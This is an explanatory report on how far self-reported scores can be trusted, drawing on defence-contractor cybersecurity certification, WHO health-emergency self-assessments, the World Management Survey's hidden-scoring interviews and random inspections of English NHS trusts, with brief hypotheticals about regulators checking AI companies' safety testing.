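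Self-reported scores are much less useful for measuring progress. The average score rose by 18 points, while the share of contractors who were extremely or very confident in their score's accuracy fell from 89% to 65%. Contractors may have improved their security and also examined their answers more closely as outside assessment approached. Without scores from outside assessors, it is impossible to tell how much of the rise is real.

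Figures on confidence also vary between surveys. Kiteworks' *273 DIB Contractors Reveal CMMC 2.0 Readiness Gaps* found that 96% of contractors were confident their scores would hold up under scrutiny. "Confident" is a weaker answer than "very confident", which may explain some of the difference. Kiteworks also sells products to contractors, and both companies benefit if contractors worry about compliance.

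### The plan for outside assessment

The department had already decided that self-scores were not enough. In response to the 2019 audit, it set up the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), a programme to confirm that companies meet the requirements they have agreed to. Companies complained that the first version was complicated and expensive, so the department announced a simpler one in 2021. It began applying this version to contracts on 10 November 2025.

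CMMC has three levels, based on the sensitivity of the information a company handles. The table shows the checks in the full plan and those that remain after the suspension.

| Level | Information | Requirements | Full plan | During the suspension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Non-public contract information | 15 | Self-assessment every year | Unchanged |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | Outside assessment every three years if the information is defence-related, otherwise self-assessment | Self-assessment every three years |
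| 3 | Critical controlled unclassified information | 134 | Assessment by DIBCAC every three years | Contracts may not require it |

Companies must also affirm each year that they still comply, which gives the government a more recent statement to hold them to. According to Vivid Technical's *SPRS Score Guide*, the two contract clauses that first required contractors to file scores were removed on 1 February 2026. Contractors at Level 2 still file their results in the same database under CMMC.

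The department planned to introduce the levels in phases. Phase 1 relied mainly on self-assessment, and Phase 2 would have brought in outside assessors for Level 2 from 10 November 2026. The assessors work for private firms, which have some reason to please the contractors who pay them. As safeguards, the Cyber AB, an accreditation body, authorises the firms, and DIBCAC first assesses each firm's own systems against the 110 requirements. DIBCAC's assessment tests whether a firm can protect sensitive information, but not whether it will be strict with a paying customer.

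### Why the department suspended it

On 13 July 2026 the Department of War suspended Phase 2 and every later stage. Its *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) argued that CMMC had created prohibitive costs and bureaucracy. It cited reports from the Small Business Administration, a federal agency, as evidence that the programme was driving innovative companies out of defence work.

Small businesses make up roughly three-quarters of the department's suppliers, and an assessment would take a larger share of their revenue than of a large manufacturer's. In 2021 the department estimated that an assessment would cost between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on its type. LOGZONE received about $682,000 from its two Navy contracts over nearly four years, so an assessment at the top of that range would have cost about 17% of that amount.

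Assessors were also scarce. About 80,000 contractors need Level 2 certification, according to *GAO Raises Concerns Over CMMC Assessor Capacity Amid Phased Rollout* (Smith, 2026). In December 2025 there were 92 authorised assessment firms. If every contractor needed an assessment every three years, each firm would have to complete about 290 a year, or more than one every working day. Not all of the contractors needed a certificate by November 2026, because the requirement would have reached them gradually through new contracts. Even so, Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, said there were too few assessors to meet the deadline (Lopez, 2026, *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*).

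GAO had warned about this in March, when it found that the department had not assessed or documented how it would cope if private firms could not carry out enough assessments. Officials replied that they could waive the requirement where necessary. GAO answered that frequent waivers could undermine the programme's purpose of verifying companies' claims.

The cost argument is weaker where it treats all compliance costs as costs of certification. A contractor has to meet the 110 requirements whether or not an assessor visits. If it has claimed a score of 110 and now needs to spend heavily to reach that score, it should already have spent most of that money. Certification itself adds only the assessor's fee and the work of preparing evidence.

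The CyberSheath survey also gives some reason to doubt that money is the main obstacle. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate*, 53% of respondents described their compliance budgets as "just right" and another 24% had more than enough. But a survey of current contractors leaves out companies that have already given up defence work because of the cost, which are the ones the department says it is worried about.

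### The case for keeping outside checks

Supporters of outside assessment can point to MORSECORP and LOGZONE, whose inflated scores stood for more than two years before the company corrected the figure or the government checked it. They can also argue that self-scoring is unfair, because a company that spends money on security and honestly reports a 60 may lose work to a rival that spends nothing and reports 110. Leah Foley, the US Attorney whose office handled the MORSECORP case, said enforcement should keep contractors who follow the rules from being at a competitive disadvantage. But enforcement usually comes years after the contract, whereas companies would have needed the planned certificate to win it.

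An outside assessment can go out of date, because a certificate lasts three years and a company's security can change within weeks. Davies has criticised CMMC for relying too much on assessments at a single point in time, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). The criticism is fair, but it applies equally to the self-assessments that remain, which contractors also do every three years.

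In *Reforming CMMC RFI*, the assessment firm Redspin commended the pause because the certification model did not scale to the more than 100,000 companies that, by its count, needed certification. It asked the department to spend less effort on paperwork and more on showing that security measures work, and to keep some independent verification. Because Redspin earns money from assessments, its criticism of the existing model is more informative than its support for verification.

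Some outside assessment will continue without a government mandate. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports that 78.2% of contractors in a summer 2026 Redspin survey were still working towards Level 2 certification or already had it. One reason is that prime contractors, which hold the main contracts and hire subcontractors, can set their own conditions. Only 23.3% of the prime contractors in the survey were relaxing the Phase 2 requirements for their subcontractors, although another 39.5% had not decided.

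McGuireWoods' *DoW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements, Launches 60-Day Review* (2026) advises contractors that the suspension leaves their security obligations and False Claims Act exposure unchanged. The department says it will enforce the requirements through self-assessments and "select government-led assessments", but its announcement gives no method for choosing the companies. Unless the department picks at least some companies at random, it still won't know the average reporting gap.

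A task force had 60 days, until mid-September, to review the programme and report to Davies. It asked companies how to cut costs and make better use of self-attestation, according to MeriTalk's *DOD CMMC Task Force Seeks Industry Input on Cybersecurity Reforms*. By 9 September the department had received more than 1,100 responses, and Davies said that over half supported the pause. The companies chose whether to reply, and many of those that did would have had to pay for an assessment, so their responses are a poor guide to whether self-scores can be trusted. In late October the task force outlined several short- and medium-term steps to address the programme's long-standing problems, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

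## National health-emergency systems: countries' self-scores and outside evaluations

Almost every country sends the World Health Organization (WHO) an annual score for its own ability to detect and contain outbreaks, and about a hundred have also let foreign experts score them. In 2016 and 2017, the self-scores were about 20 points higher than the experts' scores on a 100-point scale. By 2022–2023, the gap was about 6 points.

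### The annual self-assessment

The International Health Regulations are a legally binding agreement among 196 states to prevent and respond to the international spread of disease. States adopted the current version in 2005, after the SARS virus spread across four continents. Each state must build "core capacities", such as disease surveillance, laboratories and emergency plans for ports and airports, and must report its progress every year. The deadline for full compliance was mid-2012, but by 2016 only a third of states claimed full compliance, according to *Joint External Evaluation* (Bell, Tappero and colleagues, 2017). Many states, like the defence contractors, were willing to report that they fell short.

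Until 2017, countries answered a 256-question questionnaire, which produced a percentage for each capacity. In 2018 WHO replaced it with the State Party Self-Assessment Annual Reporting tool (SPAR), in which a country chooses one of five levels for each indicator. The 2021 edition has 35 indicators grouped into 15 capacities. Each level is worth 20 points, so a country at level 3 on an indicator scores 60 out of 100 for it.

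In some countries, officials agree on the self-scores as a group. *Improving global health security through implementation of the National Action Plan for Health Security in Sierra Leone* describes an annual workshop of two to three days for officials from human health, animal health, the environment and national security. Small groups discuss each indicator and the evidence for it, and then all participants agree on the scores in a final session. This should reduce errors that come from one official not knowing what other ministries do, but the officials are still judging their own work.

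### The Joint External Evaluation

The 2014–2016 Ebola epidemic in West Africa gave WHO reason to doubt the self-scores. In 2015 it sent missions to check whether other countries could cope if the virus arrived. In WHO's Eastern Mediterranean region, 84% of the countries assessed had reported emergency plans for ports, airports and border crossings, but the missions found such plans in only 30%. All the assessed countries had reported having a committee to coordinate the relevant ministries, but the missions found one in only 25%. Because the missions used a checklist designed for Ebola, Bell and colleagues treat the results only as a proxy for a country's capacity to manage a specific outbreak.

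In February 2016 WHO and its partners approved the Joint External Evaluation (JEE), which is voluntary and normally takes place every four to five years. It has four main steps:

1. The country sends WHO a written request.
2. Its officials score themselves on the JEE's own form, which covers 19 areas. The levels run from 1 (no capacity) through limited, developed and demonstrated capacity to 5 (sustainable capacity).
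3. A team of about 8–12 international experts reads the self-assessment and visits for about a week. The experts discuss each area with the country's officials and make field visits.
4. The experts and officials jointly settle the scores and choose three to five priorities for each area. The final report is public.

A country that volunteers for a JEE therefore scores itself on two forms. The studies below compare countries' annual self-scores (from SPAR or the older questionnaire) with their final JEE scores.

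The JEE is only partly independent, because the country supplies much of the evidence and has a say in the result. If officials talk the experts into higher scores, the true reporting gap is wider than the studies suggest. But the JEE can also score a country too low. Bell and colleagues note that a superficial self-assessment can leave the experts without the documents that show what a country can do. A government may also not mind a low score, since donors use the reports to decide where to help.

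### How far the scores differ

*Measuring Global Health Security* (Tsai and Katz, 2018) made an early comparison of self-scores and outside scores, using 32 countries that had both from the same year. The outside scores were consistently 1 to 1.5 points lower on a five-point scale, equivalent to 20–30 points out of 100.

Tsai and Turbat (2020), in *Is countries' transparency associated with gaps between countries' self and external evaluations*, used 74 evaluations and found the same range. To match the scales, they divided each questionnaire percentage by 20, so 80% became 4. The table applies this conversion to some of their averages.

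| Capacity | Self-score, 2016 | JEE score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to outbreaks | 4.25 | 2.50 | 1.75 |
| Preparedness | 3.75 | 2.20 | 1.55 |
| Diseases that spread from animals | 4.47 | 2.94 | 1.53 |
| Surveillance | 4.39 | 3.31 | 1.08 |
| Chemical emergencies | 3.03 | 2.23 | 0.80 |
| Human resources | 3.17 | 2.90 | 0.27 |

The self-scores are averaged over 127 countries and the JEE scores over 74, so the gaps are approximate. Of the 13 capacities, response had the largest gap and human resources had the smallest. Tsai and Turbat suggest that human resources are easier to judge because every country has health professionals and a training programme, whatever their quality.

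The conversion also hides some inflated self-scores among weak countries. The lowest JEE score is 1, so a country with nothing in place would score 0 on the questionnaire but 1 on the JEE, and would appear to underrate itself.

Tsai and Turbat tested whether governments were inflating their scores on purpose. They expected smaller gaps between self-scores and outside evaluations in countries with strong civil liberties, because journalists and the public there can challenge official claims. Large gaps were actually more common in those countries. After adjusting for development, they found that civil liberties made no significant difference, while more developed countries had about three times the odds of a large gap. They conclude that experts in richer countries probably interpret the questions differently. The conversion may explain part of this result, since it shrinks the gap most for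 the weakest countries. Deliberate inflation also remains possible, because civil liberties are only an indirect measure of honesty.

### Why the gap narrowed

The gap between self-scores and JEE scores almost disappeared when WHO changed the self-assessment form, according to *Improvement in annual reporting of self-assessments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (Kandel, Chungong and Mahjour, 2019). In 2017, self-scores averaged 75% and JEE scores 56%, with a correlation of 0.59. The largest gap was again in response, at 30 points. In 2018, the first year of the new form, SPAR, the averages were 53.2% and 52.6%, and the correlation rose to 0.87.

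Kandel and colleagues, who work for WHO, credit the simpler form and its more specific descriptions of each level. They also think that ministries learned to consult one another while preparing for a JEE. The form cannot be the whole explanation, because Tsai and Turbat found that self-scores fell on every capacity between 2016 and 2017, when countries were still using the old questionnaire. Countries may have become more careful because they expected outside experts to visit, and some may also have lost real capacity for lack of money.

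Countries' average self-scores for preparedness fell by about 22 points between 2017 and 2018. The outside scores fell by about 3, though the countries evaluated in the two years were not necessarily the same. WHO avoided this break by using the 2018 scores as the baseline for a new preparedness index.

The most recent comparison is less favorable to SPAR. In *Estimating global public health security preparedness capacity*, Bishowkarma, Bell and colleagues (2026) matched 108 JEEs from 93 countries with self-scores from the same year, indicator by indicator. Self-scores were 13.2 points higher on average from 2016 to 2023. The average gap fell from 20 points in 2016–2017 to 8 in 2018–2020 and 6 in 2022–2023. Over the whole period, the gaps were largest for early warning surveillance, emergency response and infection control in health care, at more than 20 points each.

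In 2022–2023 the difference was not statistically significant for 25 of the 28 indicators. But only 22 evaluations took place in that period, so a real difference can easily fail to reach significance. Bishowkarma and colleagues work for WHO, which designed SPAR and helped design the JEE.

Another reason for caution about the 6-point gap is that every country in the comparison had a JEE that year. A country that has just settled its JEE scores can enter similar ones in SPAR, and Sierra Leone's officials discuss both sets of indicators at the same workshop. The gap could be much wider in countries that have not invited outside experts for years, or ever.

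### Correct ranking and correct level

Self-scores can rank countries correctly and still make them all look better prepared than they are. If every country added 20 points to its self-score, the correlation with the outside scores would not change.

Suppose five countries have these scores out of 100:

| Country | Outside score | Self-score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 52 | 22 |
| B | 40 | 57 | 17 |
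| C | 50 | 73 | 23 |
| D | 60 | 76 | 16 |
| E | 70 | 92 | 22 |

The self-scores put the countries in the same order as the outside evaluations, with a correlation of 0.98, but they are 20 points too high on average. A donor that can afford to help two countries would correctly choose A and B from the self-scores. A donor that helps every country below 60 would also choose only A and B, and would miss C, whose outside score is below 60. If WHO considered a score of 70 adequate, three countries would appear to meet the standard when only E does.

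Real self-scores rank countries less reliably than this. If both sets of scores roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.59 means that, of two randomly chosen countries, the one with the higher self-score would be the better prepared about 70% of the time. At a correlation of 0.87, this rises to about 84%, compared with 50% for guessing. *An ecological study on the association between International Health Regulations (IHR) core capacity scores and the Universal Health Coverage (UHC) service coverage index* found correlations between 0.51 and 0.79 for individual pairs of SPAR and JEE items, with SPAR scores generally higher. The ranking is useful for separating strong countries from weak ones, but not for deciding which of two similar countries is better prepared. If the gaps between self-scores and outside scores vary enough from country to country, the order can reverse, as it can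 with nursing homes' fall rates.

Bishowkarma and colleagues found the closest agreement among countries whose self-score and JEE score averaged below 40 or above 80, and argue that low scores reliably identify countries that need help. But a country with a JEE score of 30 and a self-score of 70 would average 50 and fall in the middle group, even though the outside experts consider it weak. A donor can probably trust a low self-score, since few governments have a reason to understate their abilities except to attract aid, but it can't assume that every weak country has reported one.

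### Did the scores predict what happened in the pandemic?

COVID-19 let researchers test the outside scores as well as the self-scores. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, a study of 177 countries, notes that an interim WHO assessment in April 2021 found no correlation between 100 countries' JEE scores and their COVID-19 outcomes.

Jain, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Joint External Evaluation scores and communicable disease deaths*, compared 91 countries, adjusting for differences such as the share of people aged 65 or over, health spending and access to care. Three months into the pandemic, countries with higher JEE scores had recorded more COVID-19 deaths per person. The relationship was not significant at six or twelve months. Higher scores were associated with fewer deaths from other communicable diseases in 2019. Jain and colleagues suggest that the JEE may be better suited to small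 outbreaks of known diseases, partly because it focuses on whether a capacity exists rather than on its quality or how quickly a country can expand it. For example, a country could get credit for having a laboratory test even if it couldn't run thousands of tests a day.

The results for self-scores are somewhat better. Tsai and Tipayamongkholgul (2020) found that countries with higher self-reported capacities tended to have better disease-control outcomes before COVID-19. *Learning from COVID-19*, a review of research on SPAR, reports that higher scores generally went with fewer COVID-19 cases, though the effects weakened over time and some high-scoring countries had high death rates. The studies covered different countries and outcomes, so they don't show that SPAR is more accurate than the JEE.

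Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer object in *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?* (2023) to using the pandemic as a test of preparedness indices, because well-prepared countries may look worse if they count their dead more completely. Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues support this objection in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (2024) with evidence that better-prepared countries recorded infections and deaths more fully. More complete recording could explain why Jain and colleagues found more recorded deaths in high-scoring countries early in the pandemic.

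One way around the problem is to use estimates of excess deaths, meaning deaths from all causes above the number normally expected. Stoto and colleagues cite a study that did this for the Global Health Security Index, a separate ranking of countries launched in 2019. After adjusting for age, the study found that countries with higher scores had fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. The component most strongly linked to deaths was the "risk environment", which includes government effectiveness and public trust. The more traditional measures of preparedness had weaker links, even with this better way of counting deaths.

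Stoto and colleagues also argue that a single death total is too crude, since a country might do well before vaccines arrive and badly afterwards. In their view, SPAR exists to hold countries to their obligations and the JEE to find gaps, and neither needs to predict deaths to do that. This is a reasonable defence of using the scores to decide what to fix, but it is less convincing when governments or WHO use them to indicate how safe a country is, because higher-scoring countries should then cope better, other things being equal.

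Neither result settles whether the self-scores are accurate. A government can truthfully report that it has an emergency plan and then ignore the plan when a pandemic arrives, so a country with an accurate score can still have a bad outcome. WHO's monitoring framework also includes simulation exercises and reviews after real emergencies, which can test both whether a plan exists and whether it works.

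## Factory managers: structured interviews that hide the scoring

Nursing homes, defence contractors and health ministries all know which answers make them look good. The World Management Survey, an academic study of how managers run their organisations, tries to get more accurate answers by not telling the people it interviews which answers score well. The economists Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen first ran it in the summer of 2004, to help explain why some factories are much more productive than others in the same industry. Interviewers phoned plant managers, asked how they ran their factories, and scored the answers without telling the managers.

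The first results, in Bloom and Van Reenen's *Measuring and Explaining Management Practices across Firms and Countries* (2007), cover 732 manufacturers: 290 in the United States, 156 in Germany, 151 in Britain and 135 in France. The median firm had 675 employees. About 54% of the firms contacted took part. They were slightly larger than the firms that didn't but performed no better, so the results probably don't describe only successful firms.

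The interviews covered 18 practices: three in shop-floor operations, five in monitoring, five in setting targets and five in incentives, such as pay and promotion. Interviewers scored each practice from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), using a grid from the consultancy McKinsey. A firm's management score is the average of its 18 practice scores.

### From question to score

One of the 18 practices is performance tracking. The interviewer starts with an open request, "Tell me how you track production performance." A manager might reply that the plant tracks everything. The interviewer then asks which indicators the plant uses, how often staff measure them and who sees the results. The interviewer also asks whether a visitor walking through the factory could tell how it was doing, and keeps asking questions until they know enough to choose a score. The grid describes scores of 1, 3 and 5, and interviewers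 can also give a 2 or a 4.

| Score | Description in the grid | Example from a US firm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tracking is ad hoc, and the measures do not directly show whether the business is meeting its objectives | The manager asks for reports only when output seems low. He last did so about eight months ago, and stopped after a week when output recovered |
| 3 | The firm formally tracks most key indicators, and senior managers oversee the tracking | The firm bar-codes every product and follows it through production, but does not share the figures with workers |
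| 5 | The firm tracks performance continuously and shows the results to all staff, using visual tools | Screens beside every production line show progress towards the daily target, and the manager discusses the results with the shop floor each morning |

If a questionnaire had asked "Do you track production performance?", the manager who had not asked for a report in eight months could truthfully have ticked "yes." He gets a score of 1 because the interviewer instead asked what he does and when he last did it.

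### Which errors the design addresses

Bloom and Van Reenen call their method "double-blind" because managers do not know about the scoring and interviewers do not know the firm's financial results. The table lists these and other design features, with the error each should reduce.

| Feature | Error it should reduce |
|---|---|
| Managers do not know about the scoring | Deliberately shading answers towards a high score |
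| Questions are open | Picking up hints about the right answer from the question |
| Interviewers ask for examples | Describing a policy or an aspiration instead of what happens |
| Interviewers do not know the firm's results | Giving successful firms the benefit of the doubt |
| Interviewers speak to plant managers, not top executives | Not knowing what happens day to day |
| A second person scores some interviews | Applying the grid inconsistently |
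| Each interviewer conducts many interviews (more than 50 on average) | Being stricter or more lenient than other interviewers, which researchers can then adjust for |

Hiding the scoring mainly helps against deliberate distortion. A manager who mistakenly believes his plant tracks everything will probably say so whether or not he knows about the scoring. Asking him for an example works better against this kind of error, because he may not be able to think of one.

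Some errors remain. Scores were highest when interviewers spoke to senior managers on a Friday morning and lowest when they spoke to junior managers on a Monday afternoon. Bloom and Van Reenen recorded the time of each interview and the manager's seniority so they could adjust for these differences.

### Testing the scores

As the survey expanded to about 20 countries, the researchers had a second person listen silently to almost three-quarters of the interviews and score them independently. *Management Practices Across Firms and Countries* (Bloom, Genakos and colleagues, 2012) reports a correlation of 0.887 between the two scores. Trained interviewers evidently apply the grid in much the same way. But if a manager exaggerates, both scorers hear the same exaggeration, so their agreement is little evidence that the answers are true.

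Interviewing a different manager at the same firm is a harder test. Bloom and Van Reenen did this at 64 firms, usually at a different plant and always with a different interviewer, and found a correlation of 0.734. In the larger survey, repeat interviews at 222 firms gave a correlation of 0.51. If the errors in the two interviews are independent, the correlation estimates the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between firms, which is about half in the larger survey. Some of the rest is also real, because two plants in the same firm can have different practices.

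Two managers may still exaggerate in the same way, so Bloom and Van Reenen also compared the scores with company accounts. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of management scores was associated with 3.2% to 7.5% higher productivity, depending on what else they adjusted for. Higher-scoring firms were also more profitable, and their sales grew faster. Low scores were associated with a significantly higher risk of bankruptcy in the year after the survey, though this finding rests on only eight bankruptcies.

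These results do not show that better management caused the better performance, but Bloom and Van Reenen needed only to show that the scores were more than "cheap talk". A more serious objection is that managers of successful firms may describe everything favourably. If so, a recent improvement in productivity should raise a firm's score, because psychologists have found that people's answers respond more to recent changes than to long-standing conditions. But Bloom and Van Reenen found no significant relationship between the score and the previous year's productivity growth. They also found higher scores in more competitive industries, where profit margins had been lower. Both findings weaken the objection, although neither directly tests whether a manager's account was accurate.

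None of these tests measures the reporting gap, because an exaggeration shared by all the managers would not change a correlation. The tests support using the scores to compare firms, but researchers would have to observe the factories to know whether a firm that scores 4 deserves that score.

### When managers rated their own firms

At the end of the interview, the researchers also asked managers to rate the overall management of their firm from 1 to 5, leaving out their own performance so that modesty would not lower the rating. By 2007 the survey covered more than 4,000 manufacturers in Europe, the United States and Asia. Bloom, Dorgan and colleagues (2007), in *Management Practice & Productivity*, found that these ratings were not well correlated with either the interview score or the firm's business results. This was true in every region, and in both well-managed and badly managed firms.

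*Why Do We Undervalue Competent Management?*, a Harvard Business Review article that BusinessDay reprinted, describes a version of the question with a scale from 1 to 10. The researchers found "zero correlation" between the managers' ratings and the measured quality of management. The median rating was 7, according to a longer extract in the blog post *Ainda em "Why Do We Undervalue Competent Management?" sublinhei* (2017).

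The researchers call the ratings very optimistic, but a 7 is hard to interpret when nobody has defined it. The lack of correlation is a bigger problem for a regulator, because it means the ratings could not separate good firms from bad ones. Countries' self-scores for health emergencies were too high but still ranked countries fairly well.

Managers gave useful answers and useless ratings in the same phone call, so the difference probably has more to do with the questions than with the managers' honesty. Part of the difference is statistical, since a single answer contains more random error than an average of 18 scores. Managers also had to decide for themselves what "well managed" meant. Bloom, Dorgan and colleagues suggest that most firms never compare their management with that of other firms. If so, many managers had no good basis for a rating.

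### The Census Bureau's written version

The interviews are expensive, so the researchers worked with the US Census Bureau on a written alternative, the Management and Organizational Practices Survey (MOPS). The bureau first sent it out as part of its annual survey of manufacturers for 2010. Plant managers answer multiple-choice questions, such as how often the plant tracks its performance indicators, with options from "hourly" to "never".

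*International Data on Measuring Management Practices* (Bloom, Lemos and colleagues, 2016) compares the two surveys. MOPS cost about $1.2 million for 35,000 responses, or $35 each, while an interview cost $400–500, so interviewing 35,000 managers would have cost at least $14 million. The law required plants to return the MOPS form, and about 80% did, while about 40% of firms agreed to an interview.

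The researchers tested the form's reliability using about 500 plants where two managers had completed it. The two managers' scores had a correlation of 0.5, so about half the variation in scores was error. The correlation for repeat interviews was similar, at 0.51, but the interviewed managers worked at different plants, while the MOPS managers were describing the same one. The interviews are therefore probably somewhat more reliable. Bloom, Lemos and colleagues also expect them to be more accurate, because an interviewer can ask for examples, whereas someone filling in a form may misread a question or rush. They helped design both surveys, so they have no obvious reason to favour one.

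The written answers are still informative. MOPS scores predicted a plant's future performance about as well as its measured productivity did. *Do Well Managed Firms Make Better Forecasts?* (Bloom, Kawakubo and colleagues, 2021) found that management scores from a British survey of 8,000 firms were highly correlated with productivity and profitability. Firms with higher scores also forecast their own sales more accurately.

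MOPS respondents can see every possible answer and can often guess which one is best. Their scores still predict performance, which suggests that asking about specific practices may matter more than hiding the scoring. The comparison is inconclusive because the two surveys also differ in format and in who responds. Managers also had little to gain by misleading the Census Bureau, which uses the answers for statistics. Hiding the scoring may matter much more when a contract or licence depends on the result.

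### Other ways to improve the answers

Many of the World Management Survey's follow-up questions ask for a particular case, such as the most recent performance meeting or the last time a manager missed a target. To answer, a manager has to remember or invent details, which is harder than agreeing with a general statement. The evidence for this technique is indirect. Scores based partly on recent examples predicted performance, while the managers' overall ratings did not, but the researchers did not test the questions about recent events separately. A single event may be unusual, so an interviewer should ask about two or three and choose them rather than let the manager pick the best.

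**Asking for documents.** An interviewer on the phone cannot see whether there are screens beside the production line. Asking to see a document can expose a false claim quickly, as when the World Health Organization's Ebola missions found far fewer emergency plans than countries had reported. But a written plan shows only that somebody wrote it. Records that staff create as they work, such as dated test results or meeting minutes, are better evidence of practice and harder to produce just before an inspection.

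**Interviewing several staff separately.** If one manager's answers are half signal and half noise, averaging the answers of several managers should help. When the correlation between two managers is *r* and their errors are independent, the reliability of an average over *n* managers is

*nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

With *r* = 0.5, the reliability is 0.50 for one manager, 0.67 for two and 0.80 for four. But averaging does not remove an error that all the managers share, which can happen if the chief executive has briefed them all or they all answer from the same written policy.

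Staff at different levels may be less likely to share the same errors. In *Do CEOs Know Best?*, Bloom, Cheng and colleagues analysed a survey of about 1,000 Chinese firms that questioned chief executives and random samples of senior managers and workers. Each group's scores correlated with the firm's performance, so workers' answers are informative too. The spread of scores was also similar in each group, though workers and executives at the same firm may still have disagreed. In Britain, Grous visited 23 aerospace firms and interviewed the plant manager and up to three other people at each. Bloom, Genakos and colleagues cite his work as further evidence that the management scores are consistent.

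An **anchoring vignette** is a short description of a fictional case that respondents rate on the same scale as themselves, which helps researchers see how each respondent uses the scale. Suppose a regulator asks two AI companies to rate their own safety testing from 1 to 5, and both answer 4. It also asks them to rate a fictional company that tests each major release for two days but has never delayed one because of the results. Company A gives the fictional company a 2 and company B gives it a 5, so A considers its own testing better than the fictional company's and B considers its own worse. The regulator can compare these positions instead of treating the two 4s as equal.

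The best-known evidence comes from political surveys. King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in government. Chinese respondents reported having more say than Mexican respondents did, but the order reversed after the researchers used vignettes to correct for differences in how people used the scale.

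Vignettes might also have helped with countries' self-scores for health emergencies, if experts in richer countries do interpret the questions differently. But the method relies on respondents judging themselves and the fictional case by the same standard. A company that wants to deceive the regulator can rate the fictional company honestly and still exaggerate its own score. Vignettes are less necessary in the World Management Survey because trained interviewers, not managers, apply the scale.

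### Hidden scoring in regulation

Hiding the scoring is deception, and Stanford University's ethics committee had to approve it. According to Bloom and Van Reenen, the committee accepted it because it was necessary to get unbiased answers, it was limited and temporary (managers received an explanation afterwards), and the data were confidential and so posed no risk to the managers. A regulator could not usually make the last argument, since its scores may affect whether a company keeps a licence. Companies can also reasonably expect to know the standard they have to meet, and in many countries they could challenge a decision based on secret criteria. US defence contractors, for example, can read all 110 of their security requirements and look up how many points they would lose for failing to meet each one.

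Even a regulator with the power to hide its scoring could not do so for long. The World Management Survey has published its questions and scoring grid in its *Manufacturing Survey Instrument* (2010). *Management practices and productivity among manufacturing businesses in Great Britain* (Awano, Heffernan and Robinson, 2017) includes the scoring schedule for Britain's written survey as an annex. Publishing the scoring lets other researchers check and reuse the method. It probably does little harm when managers get only a report in return for taking part, but a company whose licence was at stake would study the grid or hire a consultant who had studied it.

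Managers who had read the scoring grid could inflate their scores more easily on some questions than on others. When asked why the firm introduced modern manufacturing techniques, a manager who answers "Because others were using them" gets a 1, while one who gives a reason based on the firm's business objectives gets a 5. Anyone who knows the grid can give the better answer in a sentence. A high score for performance tracking is harder to fake, because the manager would have to describe indicators, meetings and displays that do not exist, and a visitor could check.

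The need for skilled interviewers is another constraint. *World Management Survey at 18* (Scur, Sadun and colleagues, 2021) describes a version with a much more detailed grid, close to a checklist, that less experienced interviewers can use. According to the World Management Survey's *D-WMS*, the researchers developed it for developing countries, where many schools and hospitals had scored close to the minimum on the original grid. If most of an industry is weak, a regulator might need a similar grid to tell which providers are worst. But a more detailed grid also shows companies more precisely what to say.

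A regulator can publish its standard and tell AI companies that it will ask how they tested their releases, without saying which releases it will ask about. At the interview, it would pick one and ask who ran the tests, when the tests finished and what happened after a bad result. It could then put the same questions separately to an engineer who worked on that release. A company could still prepare a story for every release, but this would take far more work than memorising the best answer on a public scale.

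## English health trusts and Gujarat factories: checking a sample

Having outsiders assess every provider is expensive, as the US defence department found, but a regulator can estimate how far to trust a whole industry's self-reports by inspecting a modest random sample of providers. England's health regulator did this for several years, and also visited the providers it considered riskiest. In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers used random checks to test the outside auditors that factories hire, and found that a large share of the auditors' readings were false.

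### The annual health check

The National Health Service (NHS) in England works through public bodies called trusts, which run hospitals, ambulances and mental health services or buy care for local people. In 2005 their regulator, the Healthcare Commission, began replacing its old "star ratings" with an annual health check. The check started from 24 core standards, a minimum level of performance set by the Department of Health on matters such as safety and record-keeping. It had five steps:

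1. The trust's board publicly declared whether the trust had met each standard.
2. Patients' groups and local authorities commented on the trust's performance.
3. The Commission compared the declaration with these comments and with other data, such as its yearly surveys of patients.
4. Inspectors visited the trusts that seemed most likely to be failing, and a random selection of the others.
5. The Commission published a rating for each trust, from "weak" to "excellent".

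In the first year, which ended in March 2006, the boards of 43% of the 570 trusts declared that they had not met at least one standard, according to the Healthcare Commission's *Annual report 2006/2007* (2007). One in five trusts admitted to problems with managing records. The Commission inspected about 68 trusts (12%) because its data suggested a risk, and about another 68 chosen at random.

The inspectors often disagreed with the boards. The Commission admitted that it had to downgrade half of the NHS organisations it inspected, according to LaingBuisson News' *Risk-based inspections here to stay*. Joyce Robins of the campaign group Patient Concern gave BBC News (2006) a figure of over four in ten for the random inspections. If she was counting downgraded trusts and both figures cover the first year, the rate among trusts chosen for risk was a little under 60%, because the two groups were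 the same size and the overall rate was about half. The Commission's data would then have been only slightly better than chance at identifying weak trusts.

*Healthcheck*, an article in HSJ, a magazine for health managers, gives a much lower count of 11 trusts whose self-declared ratings fell after inspection. It may cover a different year or count something different, since a trust could lose one of its 24 standards and keep its overall rating.

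In the first year, 57% of trusts claimed to meet every standard. The share rose in the second year, according to WiredGov's *Healthcare watchdog to cross-check NHS performance as trusts make* (2007), but fell to about half in 2008–09, according to a headline in HSJ's *All Annual health check articles*. The Commission inspected 87 trusts in the second year and chose most of them using patients' views and other information, according to a later press release on WiredGov. By mid-2008 about half of the visits went to trusts whose declarations conflicted with other evidence, and the rest were random spot checks, according to WiredGov. As with the defence contractors' rising scores, the declarations alone cannot show whether the trusts changed their practice or only their answers. Random inspections in each year could have shown this.

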